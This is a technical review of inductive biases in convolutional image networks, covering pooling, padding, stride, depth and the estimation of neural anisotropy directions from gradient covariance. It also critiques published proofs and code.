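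The derivation takes a few steps. Apart from the folding factor, the derivative of f with respect to φ[i] is a readout weight times m[i]x[i]. The second derivative of the squared error is twice the square of that. The average of x[i]² is σ² for an ordinary frequency and ε² + σ² for the one with the signal, which produces the two terms. Keeping the folding factor would divide both by S. The published lemma leaves it out, but it cancels in the ratio that matters here,

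ζ(ℓ) = ε²m[ℓ]² / (σ² max m²).

This is the curvature due to the signal divided by the largest curvature due to the noise. Gradient descent overshoots when its step is too large for the steepest direction. Noise at frequencies with a large m² is steep, so it limits the learning rate for all the weights, including the one that has to learn the signal. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, training is fast when ζ is far above 1 and much slower when ζ is around 1 or below. For the eight-pixel example with ε = 1, the values are:

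| Cycles ℓ | ζ, σ = 0.5 | ζ, σ = 1 | ζ, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At σ = 0.5, the noise level used in the convergence test, the table ranges from frequencies that should train quickly to one that pooling hides completely. At σ = 3, all the values are below 1, so the threshold no longer separates the frequencies, but their speeds still differ. If the readout weights stay fixed and equal in size, the model's response to a three-cycle signal initially grows about seven times more slowly than its response to the constant signal.

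Without pooling, every entry of m is 1 and no frequencies fold onto each other. The ratio is then ε²/σ² at every frequency, which fits the even results the group found across frequencies in the ablation.

The model explains delay better than it explains overfitting. Although its weights multiply each other, f is still linear in x, so by the earlier counting argument the model cannot memorise the noisy training images. The failures at σ = 3 also require the flexibility of a real network.

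The model simplifies the networks in the maps. It treats pooling as linear averaging, whereas VGG uses max pooling, and it uses squared error, whereas the experiments used cross-entropy. The lemma describes the average curvature at the start of training, and the curvature changes as soon as the weights do. The model also assumes that the inputs are white noise. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so their uneven spectrum would add to the unevenness of m².

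The Gaussian weights in φ have the same variance at every frequency, so the model also includes the assumption that the convolutions have no frequency preference of their own. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also analyse a variant with ReLU, whose input gradients give the same ranking by m² when inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. But that variant applies ReLU to frequency coefficients, whereas a real network applies it to values at pixel positions, which mixes the frequencies.

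### An independent check from kernel methods

Kernel methods offer a way to study pooling without the curvature argument. A kernel method predicts a new image's label from its similarity to the training images, measured by a fixed function called the kernel. Very wide networks whose weights barely change during training behave like kernel methods, and the architecture determines the kernel.

Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, work out this kernel for a single convolutional layer followed by average pooling over ω neighbouring positions. Their images are rows of d pixels with the ends joined, and each pixel is +1 or −1 at random. The kernel splits functions of the image into components, each with an eigenvalue, and components with smaller eigenvalues generally take more training examples to learn. Pooling multiplies the eigenvalues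 at frequency j by

κⱼ = 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/ω) cos(2πjk/d), with k running from 1 to ω − 1.

For eight pixels and ω = 2, this is 1 + cos(πj/4), so the factors for zero to four cycles are 2, 1.71, 1, 0.29 and 0. They are exactly twice the squared scaling factors m[j]² from the earlier example. For any window, the factors are ω times m[j]².

Here "frequency" has a slightly different meaning and describes how a function of the image changes when the image moves along the row. If the function is linear in the pixels, the components are the Fourier coefficients of the image itself, so the result applies directly to Fourier directions. The two meanings differ for functions that multiply neighbouring pixels together.

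Misiakiewicz and Mei checked the theory with simulated rows of 30 pixels. One target function summed the products of all runs of three neighbouring pixels. The other summed the same products with alternating signs, which makes it a high-frequency function. Two kernels without pooling, one convolutional and one fully connected, had the same error on both targets. A convolutional kernel that pooled over five pixels did worse on the alternating target (κ = 0.2) than on the first (κ = 5). When it pooled over the whole row, it could not fit the alternating target at all.

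These simulations are in some respects a cleaner ablation than the one on trained networks. Pooling changes the kernel but adds no fully connected layers, so the size of the readout can't explain the difference. However, the targets are products of pixels rather than the linearly separable classes of D(v).

Misiakiewicz and Mei also prove that subsampling, which keeps only every ω-th pooled value, leaves the components at frequency zero unchanged. From numerical checks, they conjecture that it makes little difference to other low frequencies as long as the step is no wider than the pooling window. In a one-layer kernel, the low-frequency preference therefore comes from averaging rather than subsampling.

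Bietti (2021), in *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, describes the preference as a penalty. Kernel regression balances the fit to the data against a norm, which measures how complicated a function is under the kernel. In the one-layer case, the norm divides each frequency by the pooling window's response to it. With the eight-pixel averages, the squared norm rises by a factor of 1.17 at one cycle, 2 at two cycles and 6.8 at three, compared with the constant. The kernel cannot represent a function at four cycles. Wider windows penalise high frequencies more, and without pooling there is no extra penalty.

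Bietti's analysis has a counterpart to each of the two mechanisms that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe. Pooling makes some functions harder to learn, though still learnable, just as poor conditioning slows learning. Subsampling corresponds to folding, which removes information, because it makes some functions impossible to learn.

All of these calculations contain m² because they model pooling as the same kind of averaging filter. The kernel results also show that a frequency with a small m² needs more training examples as well as more updates, which fits the finding that ResNet-18 eventually learns its disfavoured directions when it has enough images. But the kernel is fixed, so it cannot learn a filter like (1, −1.41, 1) that suppresses one frequency to expose another. Misiakiewicz and Mei leave the effect of such learned features as an open question.

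## Evidence on padding, striding and depth

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues isolated only the effect of pooling. They note that a convolutional network's modules can shape its bias in complex ways, and leave the contribution of the other layers to later work.

For simplified networks with random weights, elementary algebra gives the exact effects of padding, stride and depth. Researchers have also measured full networks such as ResNet-18, but those measurements don't show which part of the network causes an effect. Explanations that connect the calculations to the measurements are therefore still conjectures.

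The calculations below use the gradient covariance G, the outer product of the input gradient with itself, averaged over random starting weights. For a direction v, vᵀGv is the network's average squared sensitivity to a small change along v. A network that starts insensitive to v tends to learn it slowly, so G is a rough guide to which directions the network will learn.

### Convolution without borders or pooling

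Convolution alone does not favour any direction. Take a row of pixels with circular padding and a filter with three independent random weights of mean zero. The readout has a separate random weight for every position. If u is the gradient with respect to the filter's output, the gradient at pixel p is

g_p = w₋₁u_{p+1} + w₀u_p + w₁u_{p−1}.

To find G, we average the product g_p g_q. Products of two different filter weights average to zero, which leaves three terms, each with the values of u at two positions as far apart as p and q. The readout weights are independent, so these terms also average to zero unless p and q are the same pixel. G is then a multiple of the identity matrix, because the average squared gradient is the same at every pixel and the gradients at different pixels are uncorrelated. An earlier layer receives a gradient with the same properties, so the result holds at any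 depth.

ReLU does not change this if the layers have no bias terms. It passes the gradient only where its input is positive. Reversing the signs of all the weights in a filter swaps the positions that pass the gradient with those that block it, but leaves the products of weights unchanged, so on average each position contributes half of what it would without ReLU. Shortcuts like those in ResNet-18 do not change it in a linear network either, because the cross terms they add contain unpaired random weights and average to zero.

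Movahedi and colleagues state a theorem that ReLU convolutional networks without pooling or skip connections treat all directions alike. Their proof starts from a fully connected first layer, so it covers neither shared weights nor image borders. The argument above supplies the missing step for circular padding. It is also consistent with the pooling ablation, in which convolutional networks with enlarged fully connected layers performed about equally well at all frequencies.

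### Zero padding and the image border

Zero padding makes the network less sensitive to pixels near the border. A border pixel feeds two outputs of a three-weight filter, while an interior pixel feeds three. If we scale the weights so that an interior pixel has a squared sensitivity of 1, then after L layers pixel p has

s_L(p) = [s_{L−1}(p−1) + s_{L−1}(p) + s_{L−1}(p+1)] / 3,

where s₀ is 1 inside the image and every s is zero outside it. The same formula describes a random walk that starts at p and, at each step, moves left, stays put or moves right with equal probability. The squared sensitivity s_L(p) is the probability that the walk stays inside the image for L steps. For a row of 32 pixels, the values are:

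| Pixel, counted from the border | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Second | 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The value for the border pixel is exactly 2/3 after one layer and 5/9 after two. Each further layer widens the affected band by one pixel and reduces the sensitivity at the edge again. In a square image with 3 by 3 filters, the vertical and horizontal steps are independent, so the value at a corner is the square of the value at the end of a row. After sixteen layers, a corner pixel has about 6 per cent of the squared sensitivity of a central one.

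This bias depends on position, not frequency. Zero padding leaves different pixels uncorrelated, so the squared sensitivity to a direction v is the sum of v_p² s_L(p) over all pixels p. The squares of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency add up to the same number at every pixel, so every frequency has the same sensitivity when averaged over the pair.

In a row of eight pixels, for example, two layers have a squared sensitivity of 0.86 to both the constant and the fastest wave. Their squared sensitivity is 0.82 to the one-cycle cosine and 0.90 to the one-cycle sine, which also average to 0.86. Zero padding with a full readout therefore can't explain why accuracy is much higher in some frequency bands of the accuracy maps than in others.

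### Averaging in place of a full readout

The result changes if the network averages each final feature map over all positions, as ResNet-18 does. With circular padding, the average of a filter's output is the average of its input multiplied by the sum of the filter's weights. Each further linear layer multiplies this average by another sum of weights. A linear network of this kind therefore responds only to the mean brightness of the image, however deep it is.

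Zero padding lets the linear network respond to a few more directions. All pixels more than L places from the border still have the same gradient, but each of the L pixels at either end can have a different one. The gradient therefore lies in a space of at most 2L + 1 dimensions, or (2L + 1)² for a square image. Zero padding only reduces sensitivity when the network has a full readout, but with an averaged readout it is the only thing that lets the linear network respond to anything besides mean brightness.

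These extra directions are weak. In a row of 32 pixels, mean brightness accounts for 98 per cent of the total squared sensitivity after one layer and about 87 per cent after sixteen. A real network is less restricted because its ReLUs can turn the contrast of a wave into a change in the average of a feature map.

Movahedi and colleagues work through a small case with three pixels and no padding. A filter with weights θ₁ and θ₂ produces two outputs, and the network averages them. The input gradient is (θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂)/2, so G is proportional to

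| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network is most sensitive to the smooth pattern (1, 2, 1), whose eigenvalue is 3. The pattern (−1, 0, 1) has eigenvalue 1. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1) has eigenvalue 0, because θ₁ − (θ₁ + θ₂) + θ₂ is zero for any weights. Training therefore cannot make this network respond to the alternating pattern.

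The example contradicts a general theorem in the same paper. According to the theorem, G for a linear convolution followed by global average pooling is a diagonal matrix, with each diagonal entry proportional to how often the filter covers that pixel. In the example, the diagonal entries 1, 2 and 1 match these counts, but correlations between pixels also produce off-diagonal entries. Without those entries, the matrix would have full rank and the network would respond to the alternating pattern.

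Batch normalisation also affects G. It divides a layer's outputs by their standard deviation over a batch of data, which amplifies the output of filters that respond only weakly to the data. G then depends on the images as well as the architecture. Movahedi and colleagues bound this effect using the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the covariance of each image patch. Their derivation uses a separate standard deviation for each position, but convolutional layers normally use one per channel, so the position-by-position reweighting they describe may not apply to those layers. They removed the normalisation layers from their networks for the experiments on natural images because they found the normalised G hard to compute exactly.

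### Stride patterns and the comb in ResNet-18

A three-weight filter with a stride of two produces an output at every other pixel. A pixel under a filter centre feeds one output, and a pixel between two centres feeds two. With circular padding and a full readout, the squared sensitivities along the row therefore follow the pattern 1, 2, 1, 2. For a 3 by 3 filter, each 2 by 2 block of pixels has the values 1, 2, 2 and 4, which makes a checkerboard-like pattern across the image.

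Different pixels remain uncorrelated, so the average over the sine and cosine is again the same at every frequency. It is unclear whether the pooling ablation kept the strides in ResNet-18, but by this measure, replacing the final average with a full readout should even out the frequencies either way.

Stride has a much clearer effect on the spectrum when the network keeps its final average. As explained earlier, with circular padding, the final averages in ResNet-18 don't change when the image shifts by eight pixels. In a linear network, the input gradient must therefore repeat every eight pixels. It can contain only waves whose number of cycles across the image is a multiple of four, so its spectrum is a set of evenly spaced spikes.

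With ReLU, the gradient at a single image need not repeat. But if we average over Gaussian noise images, the covariance between the gradient's values at two pixels stays the same when both pixels move by eight places, so the eigenvectors of G can still be built from waves whose frequencies are four cycles apart.

The measurements fit this argument. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the estimated directions of ResNet-18 look like combs of spikes in the frequency domain. Movahedi and colleagues plotted G for four untrained networks with 32 by 32 inputs. The MLP's matrix resembles the identity, and LeNet's is concentrated around the diagonal, so it mainly links neighbouring pixels. The matrices for ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) have a periodic structure. A standard ViT applies the same weights to each patch, which amounts to a stride of one patch width.

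Stride is therefore a likely cause of both periodic patterns, but confirming this would require comparing networks that differ only in stride. Part of the repetition could also come from the order of the pixels in the matrix. If they are ordered row by row, vertical neighbours are 32 entries apart, and any network that links neighbouring pixels will produce bands at that spacing.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for decoders, which are networks that build an image from a set of features. In *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation*, they prove that upsampling makes strong signals recur at certain frequencies. Computing the input gradient of a strided layer involves a similar operation, because it requires inserting zeros between the positions of the smaller map before applying the filter. Inserting zeros repeats the spectrum, much as subsampling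 folds it.

Stride and padding can also combine to make a network treat the two sides of an image differently. Suppose a three-weight filter moves in steps of two, starting from the left, along a row of 32 pixels with one zero added at each end. The filter uses the left zero but never reaches the right one. The last pixel then feeds one output instead of the two it would feed with circular padding, while the first pixel feeds one output in either case. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh et al., 2020) traces spatial bias in trained networks to this kind of uneven padding and shows that it can cause object detectors to miss small objects in the affected areas.

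### Depth in random networks

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, studied how signals travel through very deep convolutional networks before training. They assumed circular padding and very many channels, so that sums over channels behave like Gaussian averages. In their theory, the variance of the gradient at one position is a weighted average of the variances at neighbouring positions in the layer above, multiplied by a constant. This is the same random walk as in the padding calculation, except that with circular padding the walk can't leave the image, so depth makes no position more sensitive than another.

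Depth affects the covariance between the activations at two positions of the same image. Xiao and colleagues split this covariance into Fourier modes and found that each layer multiplies a mode by χλ, where χ depends on the size of the weights and on the nonlinear function, and λ depends on the mode. A mode fades over roughly −1/log(χλ) layers. Even when χ is 1, the best case for deep networks, the only modes that never fade are those that depend solely on the distance between the two positions.

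This does not mean that deep random networks keep only low frequencies, because the modes describe pairs of positions and not waves in the image. The difference is easiest to follow for an image that is a single cosine with k cycles over D pixels. The product of its values at positions p and q is

½ cos(2πk(p − q)/D) + ½ cos(2πk(p + q)/D).

The first term depends only on the distance between the positions, so in a linear network with χ = 1 it survives at any depth and for any frequency. The second term depends on where the crests are. With three-weight filters, each layer multiplies it by (1 + 2cos(4πk/D))/3. On a row of 32 pixels, this factor is 0.95 for one cycle, which leaves 43 per cent after sixteen layers. For four cycles it is 1/3, which leaves almost nothing after five layers. The network thus retains the wave's frequency but gradually loses its position, and it does so sooner for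 the finer of these two waves.

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks with 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10. All reached 100 per cent training accuracy except the deepest, which they stopped training early. Test accuracy fell with depth until it was barely better than that of a fully connected network.

To test whether fading modes caused this decline, the group changed how the variance of the starting weights was spread over each filter. The settings ranged from all the variance in the central weight, which gives λ = 1 for every mode, to equal variance across the filter. Test accuracy fell more steeply with depth when the variance was spread more evenly, and the difference was visible from about 35 layers. A 10,000-layer network with orthogonal weights and all the variance in the centre reached 82 per cent, while a 2,048-layer network with evenly spread orthogonal weights reached about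 70 per cent.

The networks in this comparison have the same kinds of layers but differ in how their weights are initialised. The effect of depth therefore depends on both architecture and initialisation, as does the effect of padding. If all the variance is in the central weight, the random walk never moves, and the network starts out as sensitive to border pixels as to central ones.

The group measured accuracy on photographs rather than on datasets separable along chosen directions, so the experiments can't show which image directions become harder to learn with depth. The networks also have strides near the input and average pooling near the output. Strides seem to affect accuracy too, since a 50-layer network without early downsampling reached 89.9 per cent.

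Tang and colleagues reach a conclusion about decoders that does concern image frequencies. They prove that convolution and zero padding, along with several other settings, make a decoder more likely to weaken high frequencies. This seems to conflict with the calculation for random filters, in which convolution had no frequency preference. One possible explanation is the average value of the weights. If the three weights have mean μ and variance σ_w², the filter's average squared response to a wave with k cycles is

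3σ_w² + μ²(1 + 2cos(2πk/D))².

When μ is zero, as in most initialisation schemes, the response is the same at every frequency. When μ equals σ_w, the response is 12 for the constant and 4 for the fastest wave. In a linear network with one channel, the ratio between them triples with each layer and reaches 243 after five. Depth can therefore produce a strong preference for low frequencies, but only if each layer already has a slight one, for example from a non-zero mean. Training could introduce such a mean even if the initial weights have none.

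### Why depth favours solutions with few frequencies

Depth also affects which solution gradient descent finds. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar et al., 2018) analyses this effect in networks without ReLUs that use circular padding and filters as wide as the image. Each network therefore computes a linear function of the image, and the function's coefficient at each frequency is the product of one coefficient from each of the L layers.

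The cheapest way to build a coefficient b from L factors, measured by the sum of their squares, is to make all the factors equally large. Each then has size |b|^(1/L), and the total cost is L|b|^(2/L). Gunasekar and colleagues prove that on linearly separable data, under some technical conditions, gradient descent moves towards solutions that keep the sum of |b|^(2/L) over all frequencies small for a given gap between the classes. (Strictly, they show that it approaches a stationary point of this problem, which need not be the global minimum.)

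Minimising this sum favours solutions that use few frequencies, more strongly in deeper networks. For example, a solution with a single coefficient of 1 has the same squared length as one with four coefficients of 0.5. The single coefficient gives a sum of 1 at any depth, while the four coefficients give 1 with one layer, 2 with two layers and 2.8 with four. Linear fully connected networks have no such preference, and gradient descent on them finds the boundary with the widest gap between classes, however many layers they have.

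The penalty depends on how many frequencies a solution uses, not on which ones. The constant and the fastest wave have a slightly smaller penalty because each has one complex coefficient where other waves have two, but they are at opposite ends of the spectrum. The result therefore can't explain why a convolutional network learns one wave and fails on another.

The theorem does suggest that single waves should be easier to learn than random directions, which spread over all frequencies. This agrees with the control experiment, in which LeNet and ResNet-18 did poorly on most random directions. But a preference for a limited set of waves would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that this sparsity bias caused it. The filters in those networks are also only a few pixels wide, so a single layer can't pick out one frequency as sharply as the theorem's full-width filters.

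## Measuring neural anisotropy directions before training

Exact calculations are possible for eight pixels or for one kind of layer, but not for a network like DenseNet-121. One could rank directions for such a network by training it on D(v) for many v, but it isn't obvious which directions to try. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call their choice of Fourier directions almost arbitrary and see no reason to expect these to capture the full bias of every convolutional network. Random directions are no better, because a network does about equally badly on most of them. The group therefore developed a method that estimates the directions from untrained networks, without training data.

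### The definition

The neural anisotropy directions of an architecture are D orthonormal vectors, u₁ to u_D, ranked by how strongly the network is biased toward separating data along them.

This definition, from 2020, does not specify how to measure preference. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) ranks the directions from lowest to highest sample complexity, which is the number of training examples a network needs to learn to classify images by the sign of their projection onto a direction.

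Neither definition gives a unique set of vectors, because we could sort any orthonormal basis, such as the Fourier basis, by sample complexity. In practice, the 2020 method uses the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance G. The first direction, u₁, has the largest average squared sensitivity, vᵀGv. The second, u₂, has the largest among directions perpendicular to u₁, and so on down to u_D. Each eigenvalue is the average squared sensitivity along its direction.

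### From two images to the gradient covariance

The argument for using G starts with the smallest possible classification task. It has two images, x with label +1 and x + v with label −1, which the group calls a discriminative dipole. A network f with weights θ tells them apart confidently if its two scores are far apart, so the group measures

q(v) = g(|f(x) − f(x + v)|),

where g is any increasing function, such as the square. For a small step, the difference in scores is approximately the dot product of v and the input gradient ∇ₓf. With the square for g, q(v) is then about (vᵀ∇ₓf)², and its average over random weights is vᵀGv.

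Squaring the gradients before averaging them keeps them from cancelling. Movahedi and colleagues point out that the plain average, though simpler, carries no information when gradients from different weights cancel. They always cancel in a network whose readout weights are as likely to be positive as negative.

Training raises q by changing the weights, and the initial speed depends on the gradient of q with respect to θ. Let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one row per weight and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the sensitivity to one pixel changes as one weight changes. By the chain rule, the gradient of q is 2(vᵀ∇ₓf)Mv. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its average length:

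E‖∇_θ q‖ ≤ 2 √(vᵀGv) √(E‖Mv‖²).

The first square root is small if the network starts out insensitive to v, and the second is small if changing the weights hardly affects its sensitivity to v. A small value of either can slow the start of training.

The published lemma covers any g whose slope is at most αt + β, and adds a term βE‖Mv‖ to the bound. It also has α² where its proof gives α. When g is the square, α is 2, so the published bound still holds but is twice as large as the one the proof gives. When α is below 1, the published bound could fail. Using α² instead of α doesn't change the ranking of directions.

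The choice of g matters more. If q is the unsquared difference in scores, then α is 0 and β is 1, so G drops out and only M remains. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound might be an artefact of the chosen score and offer another argument for G, based on the share of random networks that already distinguish the two images.

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Applied to the squared score, it gives

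P(q(v) ≥ η) ≤ vᵀGv / η, approximately.

Here η is the required squared gap between the scores, and the probability is over random weights. If vᵀGv is small, only a small share of weights gives a gap that large, so the group argues that a solution along v will be harder to find by training.

### What an upper bound leaves open

Because both bounds are upper limits, they show that learning starts slowly along a weak direction and that few random networks separate data along it, but they don't prove that a strong direction is easy. The table illustrates this for η = 1. One column assumes that the gradient along v is Gaussian, as it is in logistic regression with Gaussian weights. The last column assumes that the gradient is zero in 999 of every 1,000 networks and large in the remaining one.

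| vᵀGv | Markov limit | Share of networks, Gaussian gradient | Share of networks, rare large gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | effectively 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 4 | no limit | 62% | 0.1% |

With the Gaussian gradient, the share rises with vᵀGv, as the argument depends on it doing. In the last column, the share doesn't change despite a 400-fold increase in average sensitivity, because the increase comes entirely from a few unusual networks. Whether real architectures behave more like the Gaussian column is an empirical question.

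The dipole also lacks the noise that makes D(v) difficult. The failures at σ = 3 depend on how fast a network learns v compared with accidental patterns in other directions. The network's sensitivity to v isn't enough to predict them, but a ranking of all the directions might be. The meta-review of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' paper accordingly describes the decomposition as a proxy for training speed.

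### Three cases with exact answers

In logistic regression, the input gradient is the weight vector θ. If the weights are independent with variance σ_θ², then G = σ_θ²I, so the sensitivity is the same along every direction.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer gives the same result. Its input gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of all the hidden units that are active at x, each multiplied by its readout weight. Products of different units average to zero because their readout weights are independent. By the same sign-reversal argument as for convolutional layers, ReLU halves each unit's average contribution. With H hidden units whose weights have variance σ_φ²,

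G = (H/2) σ_θ² σ_φ² I.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the constant as 1/2 in the statement of this result and as D/2 in its proof. D/2 is correct if the hidden layer has as many units as the image has pixels. G is a multiple of the identity matrix whatever the constant is.

The linear model of pooling from the earlier analysis, f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x), does have a ranking. Its gradient at frequency i is m[i]φ[i] times a readout weight. Each frequency has its own independent φ[i], so products of different frequencies average to zero. What remains is a diagonal matrix proportional to m². The average of MᵀM is also proportional to m², so both matrices rank the frequencies in the same order as the curvature calculation did. (The published formulas leave out a folding factor in places, which doesn't affect the order.)

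This agreement shows the connection between the analysis of pooling and the computation of NADs, which one reviewer of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' paper could not see. It holds for this model, but the group notes that the eigenvectors of G and the singular vectors of M need not coincide in general.

For eight pixels averaged in pairs, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 0.85, 0.85, 0.5, 0.5, 0.15, 0.15 and 0. Each repeated value belongs to two waves with the same number of cycles. Any rotation of these two directions within their plane is equally valid, and so is either order. In the isotropic cases, all the eigenvalues are equal, so every orthonormal basis is valid and the order is arbitrary.

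A computer will still output an order, because eigenvalues estimated from a finite sample are never exactly equal. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about random matrices, predicts how far they spread. With 10,000 sampled gradients in 1,024 dimensions and no bias at all, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.46 to 1.74 times the true value, so the top direction appears nearly four times as strong as the bottom one. This kind of spread could explain the mild decline in the MLP's eigenvalues. The directions released for logistic regression are an arbitrary basis produced by sampling error.

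### The algorithm

For most deep networks there is no practical formula for G, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Choose an image x and draw random starting weights for the network.
2. For each pixel i, raise and lower that pixel by h, and divide the difference between the two scores by 2h. The D results approximate the input gradient.
3. Repeat with fresh weights to collect many gradients.
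4. Run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the gradients vary most, and rank the directions by that variation.

In the released code, *lenet_nad.py* runs this procedure for a single-output LeNet, using 10,000 random networks, h = 100 and all 1,024 components. The image x is one sample of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel.

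At these settings the procedure needs 2,048 scores per network, or about 20 million in total. Training on 1,024 datasets for 20 epochs of 10,000 images each would take about 205 million forward passes and as many backward passes. It would also test only the directions in a basis chosen beforehand.

The amount of computation rises quickly with image size, and one NeurIPS reviewer of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' paper called the method very computationally demanding for larger inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so each network would need about 301,000 scores, and G would have nearly 23 billion entries. A complete ranking would also require more than 150,000 random networks, although finding only the top directions would require fewer.

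The script that performs the decomposition, *nad_computation.py*, saves the singular values from PCA but labels them "eigenvalues". The eigenvalues of G are proportional to the squares of these values, so a tenfold drop in the saved numbers corresponds to a hundredfold drop in average squared sensitivity.

### Why the step is so large

A finite difference normally uses a tiny step to approximate the gradient at x, but here the step is 100 times the typical magnitude of a pixel value. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that they needed a step this large to get meaningful results, and that exact gradients from backpropagation did not work. They suggest that a large step captures the coarse shape of the function and hides local fluctuations, but they leave the explanation to future research.

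For ReLU networks without bias terms, simple algebra shows what the large step measures. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number. If eᵢ is the image with a 1 at pixel i and zeros elsewhere, the finite difference is therefore equal to

[f(x/h + eᵢ) − f(x/h − eᵢ)] / 2.

At h = 100, the noise image x/h has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel, so the procedure mostly compares the network's responses to one bright pixel and one dark pixel on an almost empty image. The choice of x therefore matters much less than it would for a true gradient.

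With one hidden layer, ReLU has almost no effect. A hidden unit that receives the value a from the bright pixel receives −a from the dark one, and ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) equals a. The result is half the gradient of the same network without ReLU. In deeper networks, the cancellation is incomplete.

This may also be why the estimated directions of ResNet-18 form such distinct combs of spikes in the frequency domain. With circular padding, shifting the image by eight pixels leaves the final averages of ResNet-18 unchanged, so each measured gradient would repeat almost exactly every eight pixels, although the true gradient at a single noise image need not. Running the algorithm on ResNet-18 with several values of the step h would show how much the combs depend on it.

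Movahedi and colleagues average G over Gaussian inputs as well as over weights, so the result does not depend on a single image. They call this result the average geometry and argue that their analysis of how it changes during training justifies the 2020 method.

### The method based on mixed second derivatives

The bound on training speed also contains M, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tried to obtain the directions from its singular vectors. M has an entry for every pair of a weight and a pixel, which can be more than a trillion entries. To avoid storing M, their algorithm uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by M and then by its transpose until the vector settles on the strongest direction. It computes these products using finite differences of the weight gradients.

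For LeNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the top few directions look much like those from G, especially in the frequency domain, but they are noisier. The group attributes the noise to small second derivatives in most random networks and to using power iteration instead of an exact decomposition. They did not show results for DenseNet-121 because of the computation required. All their later experiments use the directions from G.

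The published pseudocode may add another source of noise because it averages M itself over random networks, whereas the exact calculation for pooling averages MᵀM. In the linear pooling model, every entry of M is proportional to a random weight with mean zero, so its average shrinks towards zero as the number of networks grows. The remaining fluctuations still reflect the correct ranking, but drawing more networks doesn't make them less noisy.

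The 2021 paper gives M a firmer theoretical role. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the earlier methods as heuristics and derive the directions from the neural tangent kernel. To measure the similarity of two images, this kernel takes the gradient of the network's score with respect to its weights at each image and computes the dot product of the two gradients. The kernel describes a linearised network, whose score is a first-order approximation of the original network's score around the starting weights.

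The alignment of a target function with the kernel indicates how readily the linearised network can learn it. For the function uᵀx and images x of standard Gaussian noise, they prove that the alignment is

α(u) = ‖E[M]u‖²,

where the average is over images for one fixed set of starting weights. The proof uses integration by parts, which for Gaussian images turns the average of (uᵀx)∇_θf into the average of Mu. The NADs are then the right singular vectors of E[M], sorted by singular value.

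The kernel argument also covers weak alignment better than strong alignment. The paper proves that weak alignment makes a function's kernel norm large, which weakens the guarantee on how well the linearised network generalises. Strong alignment ensures a small norm only when the function is one of the kernel's eigenfunctions. The paper also cautions that an approximation can't guarantee that these directions describe real networks.

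They therefore tested the ranking by training convolutional networks on linearly separable data. The networks did better on directions with higher alignment, and they did much better overall than their linearised versions. So the kernel predicts the order of difficulty more reliably than it predicts accuracy.

### Shapes and frequencies of the directions

The top directions differ so much between networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call them a signature of the architecture. Each network's top few directions lie within the frequency regions where it did well on the Fourier datasets. This agreement is an independent check because the directions came from untrained networks and the Fourier accuracies from trained ones.

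However, the preferred directions are often not single waves. ResNet-18's combs combine many waves, so its bias does not align closely with the Fourier basis. The ranking also does not run steadily from low to high frequencies, and DenseNet-121 departs from that order most clearly. A general preference for low frequencies therefore does not fully describe either network's bias.

### Accuracy, speed and sample size by rank

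To test the ranking, the group trained each network on datasets D(v) whose separating directions were the network's own NADs, again with ε = 1, σ = 3 and 10,000 training images. For LeNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, accuracy fell as the NADs' rank went down, whereas on the Fourier datasets it had not fallen steadily with frequency. The MLP succeeded at every rank.

These results show much of what the bounds could not. The ranking came from untrained networks, and it correctly predicted that the strong directions would be the easy ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also claim that NADs completely characterise a network's performance on data separable by one feature. The tests support the order within one basis for each network, but they don't rule out another orthonormal basis with an even sharper contrast between easy and hard directions.

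Accuracy dropped earlier and more steeply in networks whose eigenvalues fell faster. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the best of these networks on ImageNet, had the strongest bias on the synthetic data. These results suggest a link between eigenvalues and accuracy but don't establish it, because there are few architectures and they also differ in depth, strides and shortcuts.

Rank also affects training speed. The group tracked the training loss of LeNet and ResNet-18 along directions of different rank, with noise low enough for almost perfect test accuracy on every direction. Both networks took much longer to reach a small loss on the later directions. The group chose σ to accentuate the differences, so the experiment is better evidence of which directions train faster than of how large the gap typically is.

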